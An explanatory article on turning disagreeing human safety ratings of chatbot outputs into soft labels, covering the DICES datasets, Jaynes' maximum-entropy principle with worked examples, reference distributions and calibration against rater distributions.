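# Maximum-entropy labels for AI safety ratings when raters disagree

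## Safety ratings, disagreement and soft labels

A safety rating is a person's judgment of whether an AI system's input or output is harmful, or how harmful it is. Companies and researchers collect many such ratings, often from several people per item, and those people frequently disagree. The usual label for an item is the majority's verdict. The alternative is a probability distribution, such as 60% safe and 40% unsafe. A handful of ratings is compatible with many distributions, so choosing one requires a rule. One candidate is the maximum-entropy principle of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, which selects the most spread-out distribution that satisfies the constraints derived from the evidence.

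### What raters judge, and what the ratings are for

A rater (many papers say "annotator") reads a user's prompt, a model's response or a whole conversation, and answers one or more questions about it. The simplest question has two answers, safe and unsafe. BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, two widely used public collections of prompts and responses, keep their safety labels in this form.

In other tasks, raters score how harmful an item is. Raters in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) used a five-point scale, where 1 meant no harm, 3 meant noticeable but manageable harm, and 5 meant severe, possibly irreversible harm. Raters may also have to name the kind of harm. The WildGuardMix taxonomy, set out in *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), has 13 subcategories under four headings: privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses.

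As Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, developers use safety ratings as training data, as reward signals during training, and as the standard in evaluations. Rao and colleagues used about 87,000 labelled items to train a safety classifier, a smaller model that screens prompts and responses. Using the classifier to protect a language model cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards) from 79.8% to 2.4%. Ford and colleagues used 82,256 ratings for evaluation, comparing eight models from four companies on expected harm.

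### Hard labels, soft labels and vote shares

Suppose five raters judge four chatbot responses, and each rater may answer "safe", "unsure" or "unsafe". The ratings here are invented.

| Response | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Hard label | Vote share (safe / unsure / unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | 1.0 / 0 / 0 |
| B | safe | unsafe | safe | safe | unsafe | safe | 0.6 / 0 / 0.4 |
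| C | unsafe | unsafe | safe | unsure | unsafe | unsafe | 0.2 / 0.2 / 0.6 |
| D | safe | unsafe | unsure | unsafe | safe | none (tie) | 0.4 / 0.2 / 0.4 |

A hard label is a single category, usually the majority vote. Responses A and B get the same label, although two out of five raters thought B was unsafe. A classifier trained on hard labels therefore gets no information that B was a close call. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues more generally that collapsing ratings into one label makes models falsely confident on items that people find ambiguous.

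Response D has no majority. For their test set, Rao and colleagues collected three ratings per item, took the majority, and dropped any item on which no two raters agreed. This is a sensible way to get a clean test set, but it removes some of the items where a reader would most want to know how the raters split.

Averaging ratings on a severity scale loses information in a similar way. A response that every rater scores 3 has the same mean as one that half the raters score 1 and half score 5, but most people would want to treat the two differently.

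A soft label is a probability distribution over the categories, attached to one item. The obvious way to get one is to copy the vote share, the fraction of the item's raters who chose each category, so that response B's label becomes 60% safe and 40% unsafe. Earlier work that *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reviews has also used raters' stated confidence and second-choice labels to record disagreement. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) cites several settings in which soft labels improved predictive performance.

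When an item can fall under several harm categories, each category needs its own yes-or-no probability, and these need not add up to one. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) takes this approach to labelling the emotions in a text. The annotators could write in an emotion under "other", but the models needed a fixed list of eight, so the researchers filtered out the written-in answers and rescaled the rest. That step can make annotators look more united than they were. Deleting "unsure" from response C and rescaling would likewise raise its "unsafe" share from 60% to 75%, even though no rater had changed their mind.

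A soft label should describe the judgments of a target population, the larger group of people the label stands for. This group might be the adults of a country, the users of a product, or a company's own safety specialists. A vote share only counts what a few particular people said, though much of the literature treats the two as the same.

When there are few raters, the share who vote "unsafe" can be far from the share of the target population who would. Suppose 10% of the population would call response A unsafe. A random panel of five would include none of those people 59% of the time (0.9^5), and the vote share for "unsafe" would then be zero. Sampling error also affects hard labels. If 40% of the population would call response B unsafe and the rest would call it safe, a random panel of five would still return an "unsafe" majority about 32% of the time.

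### The DICES datasets

Checking a soft label against the target population requires asking a good part of that population, but most rating tasks use only three to five raters per item. The main exception in safety work is DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues describe in *DICES Dataset* (2023). They started from about 8,000 conversations, each at most five turns long, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. They drew two samples from these, and raters judged the chatbot's last response in each sampled conversation.

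| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Rater pool | 173 people in the US and India | 123 people in the US |
| Ratings per conversation | 60–70 | 123, or 104 after quality checks |
| Assignment | each rater saw part of the set | every rater saw every conversation |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |
| Expert safety verdict | none | one for each conversation |

The quality checks removed 19 raters from the smaller dataset and 13 from the larger one, for reasons that included working suspiciously fast and giving every conversation the same rating.

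Raters first said whether they could understand the conversation, then answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to a list of questions about specific concerns. In DICES-350, the questions cover harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation, and breaches of policy such as endorsing a brand. DICES-990 covers only the first three. The questions are specific enough that TensorFlow's published field list for the data has separate entries for profanity, personal information, regulated goods, and medical, legal, financial or relationship advice.

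Raters sometimes have little to judge. *SimBench* (2025) reprints a DICES-990 conversation in which two speakers establish that one of them is fine, and the chatbot then says that the other person doesn't have to talk to it. The rater has to decide whether this is unsafe for any reason.

Aroyo and colleagues computed each rater's overall rating in DICES-350 from their answers to specific questions, rather than asking for it directly. The overall rating is unsafe if any answer is "yes", unsure if there is no "yes" but at least one "unsure", and safe if every answer is "no". By this rule, just over 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

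The rule has two side effects that matter for anyone who treats the results as probabilities. It can count two raters as agreeing that a conversation is unsafe when one objects only to misinformation and the other only to profanity. It also magnifies errors, because a rater who wrongly answers "yes" 1% of the time, independently on each of 16 questions, would mark about 15% of safe conversations as unsafe.

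Even with a large panel, researchers must decide whose opinions count. For DICES-350, Aroyo and colleagues aimed to recruit equal numbers of raters from each combination of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups, so that they could compare the groups. The pool is therefore not representative of the US population. Of the 104 raters who remained, 49 belonged to Generation Z and 25 were white. The vote shares reflect this mix, so a label for American adults as a whole would need different weights.

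Choosing experts as the target population would change the labels much more. In-house safety specialists also judged every DICES-350 conversation, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority vote on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations, the specialists said unsafe and the crowd majority said safe, while the reverse happened in only 4%.

DICES is especially useful for testing soft labels because researchers can draw three or five raters from a panel of a hundred, build a label from their ratings, and compare it with the whole panel's ratings.

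### How much raters disagree

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had six university students relabel prompts from WildGuardMix without seeing the original labels. The students rated each prompt "completely safe", "uncertain safe", "uncertain harmful" or "completely harmful", and the researchers then collapsed these ratings to safe or harmful. Of 1,275 prompts, 15.2% moved from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe, so 27.5% ended up with a different binary label from the one in the dataset.

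That is a lot of changed labels for a dataset people use to train safety classifiers, but Ferrao and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases. They trained three classifiers on part of WildGuardMix and kept only prompts whose average predicted probability of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65. About 70% of the selected prompts were adversarial, meaning that their wording disguised what the user wanted. The changes also don't cleanly measure disagreement between people, because most of the original training data is synthetic and its makers relied heavily on GPT-4 to check it. Most of the prompts got only one new rating, so a different student might have changed some labels back.

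In an earlier audit of less difficult material, Rao and colleagues checked a sample of 500 items from their training data and found that GPT-4's labels for prompt harm matched the majority vote of human raters 92% of the time. So disagreement may be around 8% for an ordinary item and 27.5% for a borderline one. Borderline items are the ones for which the choice between a hard and a soft label matters.

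The six students also disagreed among themselves. On the 225 prompts that more than one of them labelled, their binary labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, which usually counts as moderate agreement. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Rao and colleagues' raters agreed about as much on their test set, which had not gone through the same filter for borderline cases. A similar statistic for three raters was 0.55 for harm in prompts and 0.50 for harm in responses, so moderate agreement is not specific to these students or to borderline prompts.

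Still, a classifier did slightly better with the new labels. Ferrao and colleagues trained it twice on the same prompts, once with the old labels and once with the new, and its average score on held-out data (F1, which balances missed harms against false alarms) rose from 0.800 to 0.811. This suggests the students were adding more than noise.

### Why raters disagree

Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three sources of disagreement. The first is error. For example, some DICES raters marked a harmless response unsafe because the user had said something harmful. The second is an unclear question. The DICES instructions do not specify whether a chatbot that changes the subject has responded safely to an offensive remark. The third is a difference in values, which can persist even among experts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), for example, board-certified psychiatrists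 reached no reliable consensus on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate.

The source of a disagreement cannot be identified from the ratings alone. Three "safe" votes and two "unsafe" ones could come from any of the three sources, but the 40% "unsafe" share means something different in each case. If the two raters who voted "unsafe" made a mistake, the 40% at best measures doubt about a question that has a correct answer. If they understood the task and hold different values, it estimates how opinion divides in the target population, and more ratings would make the estimate more precise without moving it to 0 or 100%. If the question was unclear, the 40% may describe little more than how people happened to read the instructions.

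A developer who has five ratings per item and can't afford a hundred still has to give each item a soft label. When the ratings conflict, which distribution should the developer use, and can its probabilities be trusted?

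## The maximum-entropy principle and the arguments for it

Jaynes came to his rule through a problem in physics that resembles the developer's. A physicist can measure the average energy of the molecules in a gas but not the energy of each molecule, and many distributions of energy have the same average. In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957), Jaynes proposed using the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the measurement, a choice he called "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), he presented the rule as a general method for assigning probabilities, in physics or outside it.

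The entropy of a label is

H = −Σ p(k) ln p(k),

where p(k) is the probability of category k and the sum runs over all the categories. With natural logarithms, the unit of entropy is the nat. On a five-point scale, a label that puts all its probability on one score has an entropy of 0. A label that gives each score 20% has the highest possible entropy, ln 5, or 1.609 nats.

The rule can use only what Jaynes called testable information, statements that any proposed distribution either clearly satisfies or clearly violates. "The mean severity is 1" qualifies, but the rule can't use "The raters seemed uneasy about this one", even if it is true and relevant.

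### Solving for a given mean

Suppose ten raters score a chatbot's response from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severe harm). Seven give it 0, one gives it 2 and two give it 4, so the mean is 1. The developer looks for the highest-entropy label with an expected severity of 1. This treats the mean of ten ratings as if it were the mean for the whole target population. The philosopher of physics Jos Uffink disputes this step in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*.

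The standard tool for maximizing something under constraints is the Lagrange multiplier, an unknown coefficient attached to each constraint. Here the function to maximize is

−Σ p(k) ln p(k) − α(Σ p(k) − 1) − λ(Σ k p(k) − 1).

The term with α makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the term with λ holds the mean at 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(k) to zero gives

−ln p(k) − 1 − α − λk = 0,

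and therefore p(k) = e^(−1−α) × e^(−λk). The first factor is the same for every score, so p(k) is proportional to r^k, where r = e^(−λ). Entropy is a strictly concave function, so there is only one maximum.

The mean is 1 when the sum of k × r^k over the five scores equals the sum of r^k, which simplifies to 3r^4 + 2r^3 + r^2 = 1. The positive solution is r ≈ 0.568. Dividing each r^k by their total, 2.177, gives the label.

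| Severity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Vote share | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Maximum-entropy label | 0.459 | 0.261 | 0.148 | 0.084 | 0.048 |

Each score is 57% as probable as the one below it. If the mean were 2, the middle of the scale, r would be 1 and the label would be uniform. With a mean above 2, the probabilities would rise with severity. The same derivation works for several averages. Each average adds a term to the exponent, and the solution belongs to an exponential family.

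This label looks odd next to the votes because it gives 26% to a score that nobody chose and less than 5% to one that two out of ten raters chose. Anyone who saw the votes would suspect that the response splits people, with most seeing no problem and a minority seeing severe harm. The label doesn't show this split because the developer gave the rule only the mean.

Three main arguments support using the rule anyway. The first is based on counting the ways a distribution can arise, the second on consistency requirements, and the third on limiting the damage if the label is wrong.

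### The counting argument

Someone who has no idea how to divide 100% of probability among five scores could use a procedure that Graham Wallis suggested to Jaynes in 1962. They cut the probability into thousands of small pieces and, blindfolded, throw each piece into one of five equal boxes, one for each score. If the resulting distribution has the wrong mean, they empty the boxes and start again. The question is which distribution they will end up with most often.

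How likely a distribution is depends on how many sequences of throws produce it. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (Korbel, 2026) gives an example with five dice that add up to 19. The numbers 6, 5, 4, 3 and 1 can come up in 120 orders, while four 4s and a 3 can come up in only 5. If all orders are equally likely, the first result is 24 times as likely as the second.

For n throws with n0 in the first box, n1 in the second and so on, the number of orders is

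W = n! / (n0! n1! n2! n3! n4!).

When n is large, Stirling's approximation (ln n! ≈ n ln n − n) reduces ln W to n times the entropy of the proportions, so the distribution that can arise in the most ways is the one with the highest entropy. The argument is attractive because the entropy formula follows from the counting, without any assumption that entropy measures ignorance or bias.

The same counting argument applies to raters. Ten raters can score a response from 0 to 4 with a mean of exactly 1 in 72,403 ways. The observed tally (7, 0, 1, 0, 2) accounts for 360 of these, and the most common tally (4, 3, 2, 1, 0) accounts for 12,600. Averaging the vote shares over all 72,403 ways gives 0.445, 0.274, 0.157, 0.083 and 0.040, which is already close to the maximum-entropy label. With a hundred raters, the tally nearest that label (46, 26, 15, 8, 5) has more than 10^21 times as many arrangements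 as the tally with the observed proportions (70, 0, 10, 0, 20).

The main objection is that counting ways only gives probabilities if every way is equally likely. For raters, this means that before the mean is known, each rater is as likely to score the response 4 as 0, independently of the others. Shalizi (2006), in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*, explains this through sampling. If a very large sample from a uniform distribution is kept only when it has the required average, its proportions will almost certainly be close to the maximum-entropy distribution. Shalizi sees the method as a shortcut for exact probability calculations in special circumstances, and thinks no general logic of inference requires it.

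Ratings don't come from a uniform distribution. In the smaller DICES dataset, for example, roughly ten times as many ratings were "safe" as "unsure". When some scores are more common than others from the start, each way of reaching a tally must be weighted by its probability, so the highest-entropy tally may not be the most probable.

The counting argument also assumes that the throws are independent. Korbel shows that when outcomes are correlated or depend on earlier ones, the number of ways follows a different formula, and maximizing it means maximizing a different entropy. One of his examples is the Pólya urn, where drawing a colour makes that colour more likely on later draws. Raters who could see each other's scores might behave similarly.

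Jaynes claimed that the maximum-entropy distribution is by far the most likely one to be observed if the analysis includes every constraint that operates in the experiment. He didn't claim that the counting argument guarantees a correct prediction. If the observations keep disagreeing with the distribution, the analysis is missing a constraint, and he thought the rule was most useful in these cases. His example was the classical theory of around 1900, which predicted more entropy than real physical systems had. The missing constraint was that energy comes in discrete levels, a central fact of quantum theory.

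The ten ratings may be a small example of such a failure. If the maximum-entropy label described the target population, the chance that none of ten raters would choose 1 or 3 would be about 1.5% (0.655^10). This isn't a fair test, because surprising patterns are easy to find after looking at the data, but the result fits the suspicion that the response divides people.

There is another reason to be careful about assuming that the rule will work as well for ratings as it does in physics. Jaynes noted that the rule makes reliable predictions only about quantities for which the resulting distribution is sharply peaked. In a gas with a huge number of possible states, the quantities of interest typically vary by about one part in a trillion. By contrast, the label for the ten ratings has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.17 on a scale from 0 to 4. The developer also wants the probabilities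 of individual scores, which is like wanting the energy of one particular molecule, something a physicist rarely needs.

### The consistency argument

Many formulas measure how spread out a distribution is, so a critic can ask why anyone should maximize Shannon's entropy, −Σ p ln p, rather than another. Jaynes answered that a rival would have to reproduce all of its useful properties. He thought no rival could, and expected that someone could prove it. In 1980, John Shore and Rodney Johnson published what looked like the proof. They set out requirements that any reasonable method of inference should meet, and argued that only maximizing Shannon's entropy meets them all.

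Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, list five requirements. Applied to harm labels, they are roughly these:

- The same constraints always lead to one label.
- The order in which the developer lists the categories makes no difference.
- The developer can work out the probabilities within a group of categories, such as the severe scores, separately or as part of the whole scale, with the same result.
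- For two unrelated responses with separate constraints, the developer can find the labels one at a time or together, with the same result.
- Without any information, the label is uniform.

These requirements are hard to object to, except possibly the last one. Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, a preprint of an article from 1995, reviews the proofs that they lead to Shannon's entropy and finds that the proofs either contain errors or rely on unreasonably strong assumptions. He shows that a family of measures, the Rényi entropies, satisfies the reasonable part of the requirements. A Rényi entropy has the form ln(Σ p^q) / (1 − q), where q is any positive number other than 1, and it approaches Shannon's entropy as q approaches 1.

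The choice of q affects the label. With q = 2, maximizing the Rényi entropy means minimizing the sum of the squared probabilities. For the ten ratings with a mean of 1, this gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Severe harm has a probability of zero in this label, although two of the ten raters reported it.

Jizba and Korbel trace the disagreement to the requirement about unrelated responses. Shore and Johnson assumed that if the constraints don't specify a connection between two things, the joint distribution must treat them as independent. Jizba and Korbel accept that this is often reasonable, but point out that having no information about a connection is different from knowing there isn't one. Shannon's entropy is the only candidate left if independence is added as a requirement.

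For example, suppose the developer knows only that 30% of the target population would call response A unsafe and that 30% would call response B unsafe. If the developer maximizes Shannon's entropy over the four possible combinations of answers, 9% of people would call both unsafe, as independence requires. With q = 2, the figure is 5%. People who call A unsafe would then be about half as likely as everyone else to call B unsafe, and nothing in the evidence supports that.

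This seems a good reason to prefer Shannon's entropy, at least as a starting point, but it doesn't show that the 9% is correct. The true figure is probably higher, because some raters are stricter than others, so those who object to one response will often object to another.

A larger difficulty is that consistency doesn't imply accuracy. A developer could meet all five requirements and independence, and still produce labels far from what the target population thinks. Shalizi makes this point about related axioms by the mathematician Imre Csiszár. On a first reading, he saw no theorem of Csiszár's stating that inferences that follow the axioms will be accurate or reliable.

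### The worst-case argument

The last argument concerns how well a label predicts real ratings, measured by log loss. This is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the label gave to the rating that occurred. If a label gives a score 50% and a rater chooses that score, the loss is 0.693 nats. If the label gave it 1%, the loss is 4.605 nats. Average loss is lowest when the label matches the true distribution of ratings, and this minimum equals the distribution's entropy.

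Topsøe (1979), in *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques*, described the problem as a game between an observer and nature. The observer chooses a code, which gives some outcomes shorter codewords than others, and tries to keep the average message short. Nature is assumed to choose the distribution that makes the average message as long as possible within the known constraints. Code length and log loss are essentially the same quantity, so the developer can play the same game by announcing a label. The ratings then come from the population with a mean of 1 that gives that label the highest expected log loss.

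Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, give a short proof that the maximum-entropy label is the developer's best move. In the example, p(k) = r^k / 2.177, so the loss when a rater chooses score k is

−ln p(k) = 0.778 + 0.566k.

The loss increases linearly with severity, so its expected value depends only on the mean severity. In every population with a mean of 1, the expected loss is 0.778 + 0.566 = 1.344 nats, whether everyone scores the response 1 or a quarter of the population scores it 4 and the rest 0.

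Every other label has a higher worst-case expected loss than the maximum-entropy label. The maximum-entropy distribution, which has an entropy of 1.344, is one of the populations with a mean of 1. If it is the true population, any other label has an expected loss above 1.344.

The table compares the expected loss of four labels in three populations with a mean of 1.

| Label | Everyone scores 1 | 75% score 0, 25% score 4 | 70% score 0, 10% score 2, 20% score 4 |
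|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 1.344 | 1.344 | 1.344 |
| Uniform | 1.609 | 1.609 | 1.609 |
| Vote share | infinite | 0.670 | 0.802 |
| 90% vote share, 10% uniform | 3.912 | 0.725 | 0.844 |

The vote share has an infinite loss if even a few people in the population would choose a score that none of the ten raters chose. Mixing in a little of the uniform distribution keeps the loss finite, but it can still reach 3.912. However, if the population is even roughly similar to the ten raters, both labels based on the votes do much better than the maximum-entropy label.

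The guarantee is real, but it has a drawback for the developer. Nobody is choosing the population to make the label fail, and after seeing seven 0s and two 4s, it would be strange to worry much about a population in which everyone scores the response 1. Grünwald and Dawid neither advocate nor criticize maximum entropy, and they note that minimax methods, which prepare for the worst case, have problems. Maximum entropy can also conflict with Bayesian updating, the usual way of revising probabilities in light of evidence. Grünwald and Dawid's more general theory doesn't resolve that conflict, and they quote a referee's remark that they "spread it to a new level of abstraction and generality".

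The guarantee also depends on the loss function. A common alternative to log loss is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the label's probabilities and the outcome (1 for the score that occurred, 0 for the others). Grünwald and Dawid show that each loss function has its own entropy, and that maximizing this entropy protects against the worst case for that loss. For the Brier score and a mean of 1, the safest label is 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, which is also the Rényi label for q = 2. The worst-case argument therefore gives a developer who uses the Brier score no reason to choose the label in the first table.

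Even with log loss, the developer might care more about avoidable loss, the amount by which a label does worse than a perfect one. Some loss is unavoidable when people disagree. But when everyone scores the response 1, a perfect label would have no loss, so the maximum-entropy label's entire 1.344 nats is avoidable. Grünwald and Dawid observe that avoidable loss is the more natural thing to minimize in many statistical problems. Minimizing its worst case for a mean of 1 gives another label, with probabilities 0.381, 0.400, 0.105, 0.065 and 0.049. This label's avoidable loss never exceeds 0.916 nats.

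Equal loss in every population also doesn't make the label's probabilities correct in any of them, so the guarantee alone can't establish calibration.

### How the list of categories changes the answer

The calculations so far took the five scores as given. But maximum entropy spreads probability over whatever categories the developer lists, so a different list can give a different answer to the same question.

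The effect is easiest to see without any constraints. If the categories are "safe" and "unsafe", the maximum-entropy label gives "unsafe" a probability of 1/2. If the developer splits "unsafe" into privacy violations, misinformation and hateful language, each of the four categories gets 1/4, so the probability that the response is unsafe rises to 3/4, even though the developer has learned nothing new about the response. With the 13 harm subcategories of WildGuardMix plus "safe", it would be 13/14, or about 93%.

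The principle of indifference, also called the principle of insufficient reason, assigns equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any possibility, and its results have always depended on how people divide up the possibilities. Shalizi cites the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld's demonstrations that maximum entropy has the same problem. In his textbook chapter *Discrete prior probabilities* (2003), Jaynes allows indifference only when the evidence doesn't favour any possibility over the others. Harm categories rarely meet that condition, because almost everyone would expect a random chatbot response to be more likely to be rude than to help someone build a weapon.

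A constraint on the mean reduces the dependence on how categories are divided but doesn't remove it. Suppose the developer splits score 4 into severe physical harm and severe financial harm, both still counted as 4 in the mean. With the mean held at 1, the total probability of a 4 rises from 4.8% to 7.1%, an increase of about half, even though the developer has only changed how severe cases are sorted.

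A distribution is therefore "least committal" only relative to a particular list of categories. A uniform distribution over four categories gives each the same probability, but it also implies a definite and rather alarming probability that the item is unsafe.

### Relative entropy and the reference distribution

The usual repair is to state the starting point explicitly. The developer chooses a reference distribution m, which assigns a probability to each category before taking the constraints into account. The label is then the distribution that satisfies the constraints and has the smallest relative entropy from m:

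D(p, m) = Σ p(k) ln [p(k) / m(k)].

Relative entropy is zero when p and m are identical and positive otherwise, so the rule changes the reference only as much as the constraints require. With a uniform reference, minimizing relative entropy is the same as maximizing entropy. With any other reference and a given mean, the solution is proportional to m(k) × r^k, which is the earlier formula with each term multiplied by its reference probability.

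This solves the splitting problem. If the reference gives "safe" 1/2 and each of the three harm types 1/6, then without constraints the probability of "unsafe" stays at 1/2. On the severity scale, splitting score 4 into two categories doesn't change its total probability as long as the reference probabilities of the two categories add up to score 4's original reference probability.

But someone still has to supply m, and the choice affects the label considerably. Suppose that across all the responses the developer has collected, 60% of ratings are 0, 15% are 1, 10% are 2, 10% are 3 and 5% are 4. Using these figures as the reference for the same ten ratings, and again requiring a mean of 1, gives a label of 0.551, 0.151, 0.110, 0.121 and 0.066. The probability of a 0 rises from 46% to 55%, and the probability of a 1 falls from 26% to 15%.

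Using a reference distribution also changes the worst-case guarantee. In Topsøe's version of the game with a reference, the observer tries to improve on the reference, and the guarantee covers only the size of the improvement. In this example, the new label beats the reference by only 0.007 nats, the same amount in every population with a mean of 1. So if the reference is a bad description of how people would rate the response, the label will be nearly as bad.

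Jaynes had to work out where the reference should come from when he extended his rule to continuous quantities, because the results there depend on a reference function even if nobody mentions it. He recognized that this function describes complete ignorance and that maximum entropy can't supply it, so he looked for symmetry. If someone knows nothing about a quantity's scale, changing the units from seconds to minutes should leave their state of knowledge the same, and this requirement can be enough to determine the reference. Types of harm don't seem to have a similar symmetry, since swapping "profanity" and "instructions for making a weapon" produces a problem that everyone involved knows is different.

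The more practical source is past ratings, as in the example. Caticha (2021) explains in *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities* that Jaynes designed maximum entropy to assign probabilities from constraints and a fixed underlying measure, while later versions based on relative entropy update whatever distribution a person already holds. A developer who starts from past ratings is updating, so the quality of the label is limited by how well the old items match the new one. Ratings of the deliberately provocative DICES conversations, for example, would be a poor starting point for labelling ordinary customer-service chats.

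## What it means for a harm label to be calibrated

A developer who labels a response "5% severe harm" wants the 5% to be right, much as a weather forecaster wants a 60% chance of rain to be right. One day's weather can't confirm or refute a 60% forecast, so the usual test uses many forecasts. The forecasts are calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast, 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and so on.

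*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives the formal definition for yes-or-no outcomes. A predictor p is perfectly calibrated if

E[y | p(x) = v] = v

for every value v that it outputs. Here x is an item, y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the left side is the average of y over all items that received the probability v.

With more than two categories, strict calibration requires that, among items given the same distribution, each category occurs as often as the distribution states. A weaker and more popular version, confidence calibration, checks only the most probable category. Researchers usually measure it with the expected calibration error. They sort items into bins by the probability of the top category, then compare the average probability in each bin with the share of items for which that category was correct. The error is the average of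 the absolute differences, weighted by bin size.

This requires someone to decide what "correct" means. Nobody disputes whether it rained, but a harm label could be right about several different things.

### Four possible targets

Suppose 40% of the adults in a country would call a chatbot's response unsafe, the company's written policy prohibits the response, and the response harms one in 10,000 readers.

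| Target | Question | Correct probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict | Would most adults call it unsafe? | 0% |
| Population share | Would a randomly chosen adult call it unsafe? | 40% |
| Written policy | Does the policy prohibit it? | 100% |
| Actual harm | Will a given reader come to harm? | 0.01% |

All four questions are reasonable, and a label that is calibrated for one can be badly wrong for the others.

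Ratings are weakest as evidence of actual harm. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, studied how severe crowd workers found abusive comments on Instagram. They point out that a model's fit to a group's ratings doesn't measure how much harm the group experiences, and that the workers may judge severity differently from the people the comments targeted. To calibrate a label to actual harm, a developer would have to find out what happened to people after they read the responses, which more ratings wouldn't show.

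The population share also depends on which population is measured. Bisharat and colleagues looked at a dataset of texts that men and women had rated for irony. The two groups called texts ironic about equally often (32% and 30%), but their majority verdicts differed on 26% of the texts. The same problem applies to safety ratings, because one distribution can't describe two groups that judge a response differently.

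### Why the majority verdict is a poor target

Most calibration research treats the majority verdict as the correct answer. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) use an imaginary model that reproduces human judgments exactly to show the problem with this. If 60% of people would call a response safe and 40% unsafe, the model outputs 60% and 40%. Its top category always matches the majority, so it is scored as correct 100% of the time, but its confidence here is only 60%. Expected calibration error counts this gap as a fault. To remove the gap, the model would have to output "100% safe", which would misrepresent what people think.

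They showed this on part of ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The imaginary model, which they built from the actual vote shares, had a calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, a real language model, had an error of 0.14, which a standard adjustment called temperature scaling cut to 0.03. By this measure, the model that matched the human votes exactly did worse than RoBERTa, with or without the adjustment.

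Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's distribution with the human one for each item, measuring the error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. The imaginary model then has an error of 0 by construction. Temperature scaling lowered RoBERTa's average error only from 0.26 to 0.22, although it had seemed to remove most of the miscalibration. It reduced both the number of very large errors and the number of items with almost no error.

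A developer who keeps soft labels to record disagreement is asking what share of adults would call an item unsafe. If that share is 40%, then 0% is the correct answer to "Would most adults call it unsafe?", but calibrating the labels to that majority verdict would remove the disagreement the developer wanted to record.

### What calibrating to the majority does to a model

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, measured the damage in an artificial example with three clusters of points. Every rater would agree on the category of any point in the two outer clusters. In the middle cluster, 70% of raters would choose one category and 30% another, so the majority verdict is always the 70% category. The researchers trained a small neural network on majority verdicts and then applied temperature scaling, also using majority verdicts.

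Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. In this example the best fit was T = 0.62, which would turn a prediction of 90% to 10% into about 97% to 3%.

The calibration error against majority verdicts fell from 3.25% to 1.11%. Against ratings drawn at random from the rater distribution, it rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. Two other standard adjustments gave almost the same result. An error of about 10% is what one would expect if the clusters are of similar size, because a model that is certain of the majority verdict is overconfident by 30 percentage points on a third of the items, or 10 points on average.

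Tao and colleagues then tested eight trained models on four datasets. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human ratings for each small photograph, and ChaosNLI has 100 for each sentence pair. They simulated the raters for the two skin-disease datasets, ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST. The table gives the calibration error against the rater distribution, in percent, before temperature scaling and after three versions of it.

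| Dataset and model | No scaling | Majority verdicts | Full rater distribution | One random rating per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 4.97 | 4.29 | 1.51 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10H, ViT-B/16 | 4.99 | 4.48 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | 27.79 | 10.55 | 3.22 | 2.82 |
| ChaosNLI, DeBERTa-v3 | 35.97 | 11.63 | 3.45 | 3.20 |
| ISIC 2019, EfficientNet-B4 | 25.87 | 18.72 | 9.76 | 10.09 |
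| ISIC 2019, ViT-S/16 | 21.28 | 17.04 | 7.10 | 7.47 |
| DermaMNIST, ResNet-18 | 34.56 | 22.25 | 5.13 | 5.07 |
| DermaMNIST, ViT-S/16 | 37.55 | 24.65 | 3.29 | 3.28 |

Scaling to majority verdicts helped in all eight cases, unlike in the artificial example. These models were overconfident even when measured against majority verdicts, so fitting gave a T above 1, which made their predictions less extreme, but not by enough. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10H, T was 2.03 when fitted to majority verdicts and 3.18 when fitted to the rater distribution. Majority verdicts can therefore make a model worse, as in the artificial example, but more often they seem to help while missing most of the possible improvement.

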